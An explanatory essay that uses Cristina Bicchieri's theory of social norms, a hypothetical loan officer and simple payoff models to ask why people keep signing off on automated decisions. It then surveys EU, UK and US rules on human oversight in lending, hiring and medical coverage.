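# Empirical and normative expectations behind human sign-off on automated decisions

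## What are empirical and normative expectations, and what is human sign-off?

Human sign-off is the step at which a named person approves, changes or rejects a machine's decision or recommendation before it takes effect. Banks use it for loans, employers for shortlists, hospitals for prescriptions and welfare agencies for benefits. Often the person agrees with the machine nearly every time, which raises the question of why the step survives. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms suggests one possible answer. In her theory, people may follow a rule because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. Other explanations don't depend on these beliefs. For example, the law may require the signature, or the person signing may think that checking is right or useful.

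Suppose a bank uses a credit model to recommend approving or refusing each loan application. Nothing goes out to the customer until a loan officer has confirmed the recommendation. She can overrule the model but almost never does.

The officer is invented, but real lending is similar. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The German court that referred the case thought instead that the agency's score normally determines whether and how the lender contracts with the customer. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, quotes the judgment as accepting that a poor score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

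### Sign-off, review on request and supervision

People use "human in the loop" to describe several different arrangements. Under sign-off, there is no decision until a person approves it, so a loan waits if the loan officer is out sick. Under review on request, the machine's decision takes effect immediately, and a person reviews it only if the customer objects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for something like this by giving people a right to obtain human intervention and to contest certain fully automated decisions. Under general supervision, a person monitors the whole system and can halt it or reverse an output, but most individual decisions take effect without anyone's approval.

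Official definitions tend not to distinguish between approving individual decisions and monitoring a system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This covers both an officer who approves loans one by one and an analyst who watches a dashboard of a thousand loans. The difference matters a lot for a study of norms, because people notice when a missing signature stops a loan, whereas no loan stops when an analyst looks away.

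The visible part of sign-off is a click, a name or a time stamp, which can be there whether or not the officer reviewed the case. In a review, she reads the file, compares the recommendation with whatever else she knows and is prepared to refuse it. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions, and contrasts this with a "symbolic gesture". The paper argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from Wagner (2019). One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

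A high approval rate doesn't show whether a bank's officers review decisions carefully. An officer who carefully checks the work of a very good model will approve nearly everything, and so will an officer who reads nothing. The bank needs other records to tell them apart. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists many, including how often operators override the system, how long they take to react, how often two of them disagree, what an audit finds in a sample of the logs (for example, 10%), and whether operators catch anomalies that the organisation has planted on purpose. Unless the bank collects these records and shows them to its officers, they see only their colleagues' signatures.

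### Four kinds of belief

The officer's reasons for signing depend on what she believes, and it helps to sort her beliefs before asking which of them does the work. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, use two distinctions. A belief may or may not be about other people, and it may concern what is the case or what should be done. That gives four cells:

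| | Not about other people | About other people |
|---|---|---|
| What is the case | Factual belief: the officer believes that reading the file catches some of the model's mistakes. | Empirical expectation: the officer believes that the other loan officers approve each recommendation themselves. |
| What should be done | Personal normative belief: the officer thinks that a person should approve every loan decision, whatever others think. | Normative expectation: the officer believes that her colleagues and her manager think she should approve every loan decision. |

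In this theory, an expectation is the officer's belief about other people. The word is slightly misleading because in ordinary English, a manager who "expects" a signature is demanding one. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people believe, and it can be false. The officer may privately think sign-off is a waste of time while supposing that everyone around her values it, and they may all be in the same position.

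A normative expectation in the strict sense is a belief that others see an action as an obligation, rather than as merely prudent. Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) illustrates the difference with friends who think that someone ought to diet. They mean it as advice and would not punish a lapse. If the officer's colleagues think she should sign only because she would be foolish to risk her bonus, that is also advice.

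The two cells in the bottom row are worth separating because they may affect behaviour differently. A survey that asks bank staff whether a person should approve loans measures only their personal normative beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) finds only mixed evidence in social psychology that such beliefs guide what people do, and suggests that beliefs about others' views often affect behaviour instead. It cites, among other studies, Warner and DeFleur (1969), in which the main influence on discriminatory behaviour was what people thought society told them to do. So even if all of a bank's staff say they favour human approval, their answers do not explain why they sign.

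### When a rule is a social norm

The full definition comes from Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. It starts from a behavioural rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. The situation must be one of mixed motives, meaning that people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. *R* is then a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people for whom the following holds:

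1. **Contingency.** The person knows that *R* exists and that it applies in *S*.
2. **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow *R* in *S* on condition that she holds an empirical expectation, (a), together with a normative expectation in one of two forms, (b) or (b′):
   - (a) **Empirical expectations.** She believes that enough people in *P* follow *R* in *S*.
   - (b) **Normative expectations.** She believes that enough people in *P* expect her to follow *R* in *S*.
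   - (b′) **Normative expectations with sanctions.** She believes that enough people in *P* expect her to follow *R*, would prefer her to do so, and may reward or punish her.

The contingency condition is easily met. The officer knows that the bank has its people approve recommendations, and she knows where the practice stops. Perhaps it covers new loans but not changes to overdraft limits, which the model makes alone. The normative condition has two forms, which fit different officers. One officer accepts that her colleagues' expectation is reasonable, and that is enough for her to sign, while another signs only because the manager might criticize her otherwise. The sanctions are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism, because Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from legal rules.

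Conditional preference is the most important idea here. A person's preference is what she would choose, all things considered, which may differ from what she likes. *Diagnosing Norms* gives the example of someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. Similarly, the officer may hate the clicking and still prefer to do it. Her preference is conditional if she would want to stop on learning that other officers had stopped, or that nobody expected it of her any more. If she would carry on regardless, her preference is unconditional and she signs for some other reason, such as habit or moral conviction.

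An officer can have these beliefs and preferences without having thought about them. *The Rules We Live By* treats both as dispositions, which may show themselves only when something upsets the routine. An officer who has approved forty files in a morning has probably not thought about her colleagues. Asking what she would do if the rest of the floor had switched to letting the model decide can reveal whether she has these beliefs and preferences.

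The condition about mixed motives fits the review better than the signature. Reading a file takes time, and an officer gains if her colleagues keep the bank's checking credible while she skims. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma for situations like this. Suppose two officers each choose to review or to skim. A narrowly self-interested officer ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: she skims while the other reviews, both review, both skim, she reviews alone. Skimming is better for her whatever the other does. An officer who follows a norm of review ranks them differently: both review, both skim, she skims while the other reviews, she reviews alone. She wants to review if her colleague reviews and to skim if her colleague skims, and either pattern, once established, sustains itself.

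Suppose the norm follower values her four outcomes, from best to worst, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability she assigns to her colleague's reviewing. Reviewing is then worth 3*p* to her, and skimming is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, so she reviews if *p* is above one half. An officer who minds being the only careful one more, and values that outcome at −2 instead of 0, reviews only if *p* is above two thirds. Both officers care about the rule, but either would stop following it if her *p* fell below her threshold, even if her values stayed the same.

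The 2006 definition fits the signature alone less well, since a click takes almost no effort and an officer has little temptation to skip it. But *Diagnosing Norms* gives a shorter definition without the clause about mixed motives. It defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of the people who matter to them follow it and think they ought to. Bicchieri counts child marriage there as a possible social norm, though it solves no evident problem of cooperation. By that standard, "sign every recommendation" and "review before you sign" can both be social norms, and one could hold without the other.

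### Norms that exist but that nobody follows

Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody obeys it. *The Rules We Live By* distinguishes conditional followers, who would comply if they had the right expectations, from followers, who have those expectations and therefore do comply. A norm exists if there are enough conditional followers, and the population follows it if there are enough followers. For example, fifty loan officers might each gladly review files if they believed that most of the others did, but if they have all heard that everyone skims, none of them will review. The norm of review still exists among them, and credible news that the rumour was false might bring the practice back.

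Bicchieri's illustration comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who described how the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, would mend a leaking roof at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They were avoiding situations where the norm of reciprocity applied, rather than breaking it, which makes sense only if the norm existed. A loan officer who steers awkward applications into a channel that needs no approval would be avoiding a sign-off norm in much the same way.

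"Enough people" doesn't specify which people or how many. Bicchieri calls the relevant people the reference network, meaning those whose conduct and opinions matter to someone making a given choice. They need not be nearby. The loan officer's network might consist of the other officers in her branch, the head of credit and perhaps an auditor she meets once a year. It may not include the customers, though they have the most at stake. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing the later book, notes that some members have more influence than others, so one person's disapproval can outweigh that of many. A Polish case in the EDPS's paper suggests how this might work in an office. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they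 feared scrutiny from above. An adviser there could have left a classification unchanged even while believing that every colleague favoured independent judgement.

Bicchieri and colleagues treat the number of others who must comply as an empirical question, with "at least a majority" as a convenient first guess. In practice, each person has her own threshold, and her choice depends on whether she believes enough others comply to meet it. A small drop in compliance can therefore spread. If the officers who need to see 80% of their colleagues reviewing stop reviewing themselves, the share falls, and those who need to see 70% may stop too.

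### Conduct that nobody sees

Empirical expectations usually come from watching what people do. When nobody can observe the conduct a rule governs, people infer it from visible consequences. Bicchieri's example in *The Rules We Live By* is a norm against sex before marriage. Neighbours cannot observe compliance, but they can observe teenage pregnancies, and if there are few, they conclude that young people are complying. If the real cause is contraception, they will go on believing in a norm that hardly anyone follows. Those who complied only for fear of sanctions will already have stopped, since nobody can catch them. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms of this kind may outlast others because compliance is hidden, and that they may decay very quickly once the extent of deviance becomes public.

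A loan officer's colleagues cannot see whether she reviews a file before signing it. They can see that her files carry signatures, that few loans go wrong and that few customers complain, and they may take this as evidence that she reads the files. But with a good credit model, problems would be just as rare if she read none of them, and her signature would appear either way. The bank could go on for years with every officer skimming the files and supposing that the others are more conscientious.

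The officers may also have stopped believing in the review. Each may think it pointless but take the others' signatures as a sign that they believe in it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People who agree each think they are alone in their view, because everyone behaves the same way in public. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a norm needs people to expect a consensus, and it can continue after the consensus has gone.

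Applying this to sign-off is an inference, and it could be wrong if officers already suspect that their colleagues skim. The officer knows that she skims, and because her colleagues have the same model, targets and working hours, she may well guess that they do too. She would then no longer expect others to review, but she would expect them to sign as much as ever, since she can confirm that by opening any file. If officers instead overestimate one another's diligence, publishing the override rates and audit samples on the EDPS's checklist could undermine a norm of review that depended on that mistake. The figures would not surprise officers who already suspected the truth.

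### Why the source of sign-off matters

Sign-off that depends on expectations can disappear when the expectations change, even if nobody's own values do. An officer who signs because she believes that review catches errors will need evidence about errors before she stops, and one who signs out of moral conviction may not stop at all. But officers who sign because others do and others think they should may stop after hearing that another bank lets its model decide alone and that nobody there minded. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such news. It argues that firms that keep strict human oversight will probably lose ground to firms that hand control to AI systems, and that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. The paper makes a forecast about incentives and offers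 no evidence on norms. If the forecast is right about even a few banks, though, the first thing to weaken at the rest would be the belief that everyone else still has a person sign.

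## What besides other people's expectations could keep a human signing off?

Even if every lender in a country had a person approve its loans, we would not know why. Bicchieri and colleagues warn that scholars sometimes call a practice a social norm merely because it is widespread. Their example, child marriage, has at least a dozen proposed explanations, including poverty, dowries that rise with a girl's age and ignorance of the harm. Only some of these involve what other parents do or think. *The Rules We Live By* gives a simpler example. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would wear them without that expectation because it's cold.

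Bicchieri and colleagues sort collective practices into rational responses, customs, moral rules, descriptive norms and social norms, according to the beliefs and preferences behind them. Sign-off could be any of these, and two officers at the same bank could sign for different reasons. One way to find out why an officer signs is to ask what would make her stop. Suppose the loan officer hears that other lenders have dropped sign-off, that her colleagues no longer think it right, or that a careful study found that review does not improve accuracy. Assume that the law and the bank leave the choice to her, and that officers at other lenders belong to her reference network.

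### Rational response and custom

Sign-off is a rational response if it serves the officer's aims whatever other people do. Most obviously, she may sign off because she thinks review catches errors. She would then stop because of the study but not because of the other two pieces of news, though she might wonder whether the other lenders know something she doesn't.

Another officer may sign because a signature on file limits liability if a customer sues. The study wouldn't stop her, since a useless review can still look good in court. News about other lenders might stop her if she thinks a court would judge the bank by what lenders ordinarily do.

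*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews other reasons why people often prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm, sometimes even when the algorithm is more accurate. Some people believe that experts know things an algorithm cannot. Others want to stay in control, or react more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. Evidence about accuracy bears directly only on the belief about experts, so an officer who wants to stay in control would still want to after seeing that evidence.

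Sign-off is a custom if officers do it because their predecessors taught them to, and the officers no longer remember the reason. Bicchieri and colleagues think people abandon customs fairly easily once they see that the original reason no longer holds, especially if someone offers a good alternative. If the original reason was accuracy, the study would probably lead an officer who follows the custom to stop signing off too. She would then behave like the officer who believed in review all along, so someone would have to ask both beforehand what the review was for to tell them apart.

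### Moral rule

An officer follows a moral rule if she thinks the bank owes people a human decision and would act on that view whatever others did or thought. She would keep signing after any of the three pieces of news. Even the study wouldn't stop her, because she thinks a person should answer for refusing someone a loan, whether or not that person is right more often than the model. If she thought instead that the bank owes people an *accurate* decision, the study would remove her reason for signing without changing her moral view.

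Officers who talk about rights or fairness may be following a social norm rather than a moral rule. The philosopher David Hume held that our duty to be just depends on expecting others to be just too. *The Rules We Live By* takes this as a sign that norms of justice are social norms. An officer could sincerely say that every applicant deserves a fair hearing from a person, and still stop signing off on decisions once officers at other banks did.

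*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) suggests a test based on excuses. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but hardly anyone would accept "my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for killing prisoners. A researcher could therefore ask officers whether "no other bank does it any more" would excuse a bank that let its model decide alone. Officers who say yes are not treating sign-off as a moral rule, even if they call it one.

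### Descriptive and social norms

An officer follows a descriptive norm if she signs because other lenders do. She would stop if they stopped, but she would go on signing even if she thought nobody cared whether she did.

Her response to the study would depend on why she copies others. *The Rules We Live By* describes a young employee who imitates how older colleagues handle complaints, because they probably know better. Lenders may copy one another for the same reason. If each takes the others' sign-off as evidence that it works, a whole industry may be relying on the guesses of the first few firms, which economists call an informational cascade. An imitator would stop, because the study is better evidence than her neighbours' conduct.

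A convention is a descriptive norm that people follow in order to coordinate, such as driving on one side of the road. Sign-off would be partly a convention if, for example, investors who bought loans from many banks wanted every file to carry an approval in the same form. The study gives an officer no reason to abandon a convention that everyone else still follows.

Conventions can turn into social norms when breaking them hurts other people. We blame a reckless driver, rather than just thinking him foolish, because he endangers the rest of us. Similarly, if one bank dropped sign-off and caused a scandal that made customers lose trust in all lenders, other lenders might start to condemn banks without sign-off.

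Once sign-off is a social norm, the officer's preference for signing depends on both her empirical and her normative expectations, and she would stop if she lost either one. The study would not stop her by itself, because she never signed for the sake of accuracy. It could stop her indirectly, if she thought her colleagues had read it and changed their minds.

| Why the officer signs | Other lenders drop sign-off | Colleagues stop thinking it right | Review adds no accuracy |
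|---|---|---|---|
| Rational response: review catches errors | Keeps signing | Keeps signing | Stops |
| Rational response: a signature limits liability | Keeps signing, unless courts go by common practice | Keeps signing | Keeps signing |
| Custom | Keeps signing | Keeps signing | Probably stops |
| Moral rule: the bank owes people a human decision | Keeps signing | Keeps signing | Keeps signing |
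| Descriptive norm: imitation | Stops | Keeps signing | Stops |
| Descriptive norm: convention | Stops | Keeps signing | Keeps signing |
| Social norm | Stops | Stops | Keeps signing, until she thinks others have changed their views |

Only the officer who follows a social norm would stop signing off because her colleagues no longer think it right. This change in their views is therefore the most useful of the three changes to study, but it is hard to observe on its own in real life. If other lenders drop sign-off, the officer will probably infer that they no longer think it right, so her empirical and normative expectations change at once.

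The moral rule and the liability motive have nearly identical rows in the table. A promise from the bank to bear all liability would distinguish them, because an officer who signs off only for protection from liability would no longer have a reason to do so, while one who follows the moral rule still would.

The table also assumes that each officer has only one reason for signing off. Bicchieri and colleagues point out that several motives can be present together, and an officer with two sufficient reasons will carry on after losing either. So if she stops after a belief changes, that belief contributed to her signing off, but it may still have been one of her reasons even if she carries on.

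### When fear of blame belongs to the norm

A signature gives complainants and courts someone to hold responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied how people assigned blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

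One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Two of the three had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice flying by hand. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes. In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that a system that might have braked automatically had been switched off.

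Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame in lawsuits and newspapers fell on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents came to light only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. A wrongful loan refusal also comes to light slowly, if at all, which should protect the loan officer. But like the pilots, she had the authority to intervene, at least on paper. Elish studied public perceptions of a few prominent accidents, not legal liability, so we can't infer from the study how often a loan officer would take the blame.

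If signing does shift blame to the officer, the bank has a reason to want her name on the file and she has a reason to keep it off. Blame therefore explains why banks ask for signatures better than it explains why officers give them. An officer who fears blame has to compare the consequences of approving a bad decision with those of leaving it unsigned, and she may conclude that it is safest to sign and agree with the model. Sunstein and Gaffe mention employees who defer to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong.

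A signer's fear of blame is private prudence if the consequences would follow whether or not anyone thought she ought to sign. For example, an insurer might refuse to pay out on an unsigned loan, or a court might award damages. Her fear is part of the norm when she expects people to criticise her *because* they think she should have signed. This is the normative expectation with sanctions in Bicchieri's definition.

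If she would expect her manager to criticize her for skipping sign-off even on a loan that the customer repaid on time, she fears a sanction for breaking a rule. If she would worry only about loans that go bad, her motive is probably prudence, though she might also worry only about those because her colleagues would discover the omission only when a loan fails. Her fear of criticism should fade if the people around her stop thinking that sign-off is right, but her fear of the insurer should not.

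### A model of the choice

Let *c* be how much the officer loses in time, effort and bonus by signing off. Let *k* be how much she loses by breaking the norm when she holds both expectations, through criticism or the discomfort of letting people down. She keeps signing off if *k* is greater than *c*. If she lacks either expectation, she loses nothing by breaking the norm, so she stops.

In an invented example, reviewing files properly costs an officer €20 a day (*c*), her *k* is €30 a day, and her colleagues can tell whether she has done it, so she reviews. If she then hears that other lenders have dropped the practice, the €30 no longer counts and she saves €20 a day by stopping. But she also stops if the bank gives her so many more files that *c* rises to €40, even though both expectations are intact. Her manager therefore can't conclude that the norm has gone just because she stopped.

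The officer may also be unsure whether others still follow the rule and expect her to. If she assigns this probability *q*, her expected loss from breaking the rule is *qk*, and she reviews as long as *q* is above *c*/*k*, or two thirds.

She may also have private reasons to review. Suppose review is worth *b* to her whatever others think, perhaps because it protects her from lawsuits. With the norm in force, she reviews if *b* + *k* is greater than *c*, and without it, only if *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* is €5, she reviews only when the norm is in force. If *b* is €25, she reviews regardless of her expectations about others.

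We can use the same numbers to explain why an officer might sign a file without reading it. *The Rules We Live By* gives three motives for following a norm: fear of punishment, a desire to please, and acceptance that other people's expectations are reasonable. The first two depend on other people finding out whether she followed the norm. Suppose they make up €18 of the officer's €30, and acceptance makes up the other €12. If nobody can see whether she reads a file, only the €12 counts against the €20 cost of reading, so she skims. But other people can see whether she signs, and signing costs her perhaps €1, so she signs.

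Bicchieri's own version, in an appendix to *The Rules We Live By*, is more elaborate. A player's utility is her material payoff minus a penalty, which is her sensitivity to the norm, written here as κ, multiplied by the largest loss that a violation causes anyone other than the violator. In the appendix's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting alone therefore reduces the other player's payoff by 2, and the defector's utility is 4 − 2κ. She prefers mutual cooperation, which is worth 2, if κ is above 1.

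With κ at 2, defecting alone is worth 0. Cooperating alone is worth −4, because someone who cares about a norm also minds being the victim of a violation. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 1 − *p*. She cooperates if *p* is above 5/7. (The appendix puts this threshold at one half, but with these payoffs it only approaches one half as κ becomes very large.)

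The two models differ on pointless sign-off. In the simple model, the officer faces a fixed penalty for breaking the norm. In Bicchieri's model, the penalty depends on harm to others, so if review adds no accuracy and skipping it leaves nobody worse off, the penalty is zero and the officer stops signing off. This conflicts with the last row of the table, which follows from the shorter definition of a social norm, under which a norm doesn't have to benefit anyone.

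Bicchieri's function, like the condition about mixed motives, fits a norm of reviewing decisions better than a norm of only signing them. The fixed loss suits a norm of signing, and it also makes the role of normative expectations explicit. In the appendix, by contrast, what the norm requires of a player depends only on what the other players do, and no term represents what they think she should do.

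### Norms that people follow for their own sake

In both models, what a person loses by breaking a norm depends on other people. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, object that this isn't true of many norms. They argue that people have an evolved capacity to pick up their group's rules, much as children pick up a language. Someone who has fully acquired a rule wants to follow it for its own sake and wants violators punished. Just reading about a rule, as one might read about a foreign taboo, doesn't give a person either motive.

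Kelly and Davis accept Bicchieri's account of people who comply because of their expectations about others, but regard these people as a subset of norm followers. They think she limits to morality a motive that goes with all acquired norms, including those of etiquette and grammar. An officer who has signed every file for fifteen years may feel that an unsigned one is simply wrong, without believing that customers have a right to her signature. She is hard to place in the table because her preference doesn't depend on other people, but "moral rule" seems too grand a name for it.

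In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri replies that guilt and shame reinforce conformity but are never its ultimate basis. People feel guilty about breaking a norm because they think others are entitled to expect them to follow it. If someone surrounded by liars learned that they still expected the truth from him, he would probably find this unreasonable and lie without guilt. The 2014 chapter adds that most internalised norms are default rules, which people learn from repeated cases and apply without thinking until following them becomes too burdensome. Bicchieri writes that by internalising norms in this way "we economize on thought". The experienced officer would then have acquired a mental shortcut rather than a new desire.

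Bicchieri also cites evidence against the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that people absorb their society's norms into their personalities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives three testable predictions from this view: norms should change slowly, people's own normative beliefs should predict their behaviour, and expectations about whether others conform should make no difference to someone who has internalised a norm. The evidence fits these predictions poorly. For example, norms about smoking changed quickly.

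This evidence is weaker against Kelly and Davis, because they don't claim that people always act on the norms they have acquired. An officer could value signing for its own sake and still stop when her colleagues do, because she wants to go home on time. Bicchieri also concedes part of their view in *The Rules We Live By*, where a smoker who at first refrains in public places for fear of a reprimand may come to see the merit of the rule and then refrain there even when alone.

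To settle the disagreement, a researcher would have to remove the expectations themselves, by giving officers good evidence that nobody in their reference network still signs or thinks that anyone should. Watching officers in private would not be enough, since Bicchieri also expects people to comply unobserved if they find others' expectations reasonable. The burden of signing would have to stay low, because both accounts predict that officers stop when it is high. Officers would also need a prompt to think about what they were doing, such as having to request the approval screen instead of finding it open. Otherwise they might keep signing out of habit, which is consistent with both accounts.

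Under these conditions, Bicchieri's account predicts that officers who had followed a social norm will stop and feel no guilt. If Kelly and Davis are right, some will still request the screen, feel uneasy when they don't, and disapprove of colleagues who never do. Long-serving officers should also be more reluctant to stop than recruits. If sign-off is only a default rule, long-serving officers may be slower to notice the change, but they should stop as readily as recruits once they have thought about it.

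Some of those who persist might be following a moral rule. To identify them, the researcher could ask whether a bank that has never had sign-off wrongs its customers. An officer who thinks people are entitled to a human decision should say yes, while one who has only absorbed her own bank's rule should say no.

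## How much of human sign-off is simply required by law?

So far we have assumed that the loan officer is legally free to stop signing. If the law requires her signature, that may be enough to explain it. But few laws require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. More laws let the machine decide as long as the customer can ask for a human review, or require only that somebody be able to intervene. As of December 2026, some of the best-known rules don't apply yet.

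### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest thing to a general requirement that humans make decisions. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). European data protection authorities and the Court of Justice, in the SCHUFA case, read it as a prohibition, so a lender can break it even if no customer complains.

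Article 22 makes an exception if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has a right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information. Article 22 therefore requires human involvement from the start in some cases and only review on request in others. The contract exception can matter in hiring, because the authorities' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to do the initial screening.

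A signature alone doesn't satisfy Article 22. The guidelines require meaningful human involvement, so a decision is still "solely" automated if an officer confirms every score without considering it. In SCHUFA, the Court went further and held that the credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency may be breaking the law even if someone at the bank signs each refusal. The Court didn't say how often an officer must depart from the score to show that she isn't drawing strongly on it, so cautious lenders have a reason to do more than the minimum.

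Article 22 remains the law, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

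The UK has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant decisions to be fully automated, subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank, for example, no longer needs an exception to automate an ordinary loan refusal, as long as it provides these safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

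The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a further right when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it applies even if a loan officer read the file carefully before signing it. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Member states had to apply its rules through national law from 20 November 2026.

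### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly requires that oversight be possible. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. But the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual outputs.

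The rules for organisations that use these systems don't require a person to sign off on each decision either. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets them decide how to organise the work. A bank could probably comply by having an analyst monitor a thousand loans on a dashboard. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for giving too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight and none on how long it should last.

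Article 14 does contain one strict sign-off rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. Article 26 adds that police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match made after the event, such as from recorded video.

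None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the uses affected. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. If a European employer has someone approve every shortlist in December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require it, though the employer may be preparing for 2027.

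### American rules on hiring and medical coverage

American employment rules rely more on notices and checks for discrimination than on human decisions. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. New York City requires an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools and notice to candidates. Neither law requires a person to make the decision. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and has reopened it repeatedly, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to current duties.

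California's privacy regulator has written broader rules, which apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring. A business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business generally has to give notice and let people opt out, although in some cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. An employer can therefore either have a person review decisions in advance in a way that meets these conditions, or automate them and provide the safeguards.

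The strictest American rules concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary, though software may approve care on its own. Under a similar Arizona rule, in force since July 2026, a medical director must not only sign such denials but also review each one individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

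In lending, federal law gives applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal but doesn't require that a person make it.

### Where the law leaves a choice

The table sorts the main cases in the four fields. Sign-off is *compulsory* if the decision can't lawfully take effect without a person. It is *optional* if the organisation may automate the decision but must provide some other safeguard involving a person, usually review on request. It *exceeds the minimum* if the rules listed would allow the decision without any human involvement.

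| Field | Compulsory | Optional | Exceeds the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | EU: rejections, unless an Article 22 exception applies | EU: automated sifting under the contract or consent exception. UK: most decisions. California: many decisions from January 2027 | Illinois and New York City: their AI rules require notice and fairness, but no human decision |
| Lending | EU: refusals of loans to individuals, unless an Article 22 exception applies | EU: refusals under the contract or consent exception. UK: most refusals | US federal law: refusals require reasons, but no human decision |
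| Medicine | Most places: prescriptions. California and Arizona: denials of coverage on grounds of medical necessity | EU and UK: significant decisions using health data, if the patient explicitly consents | California and Arizona: approvals of coverage |
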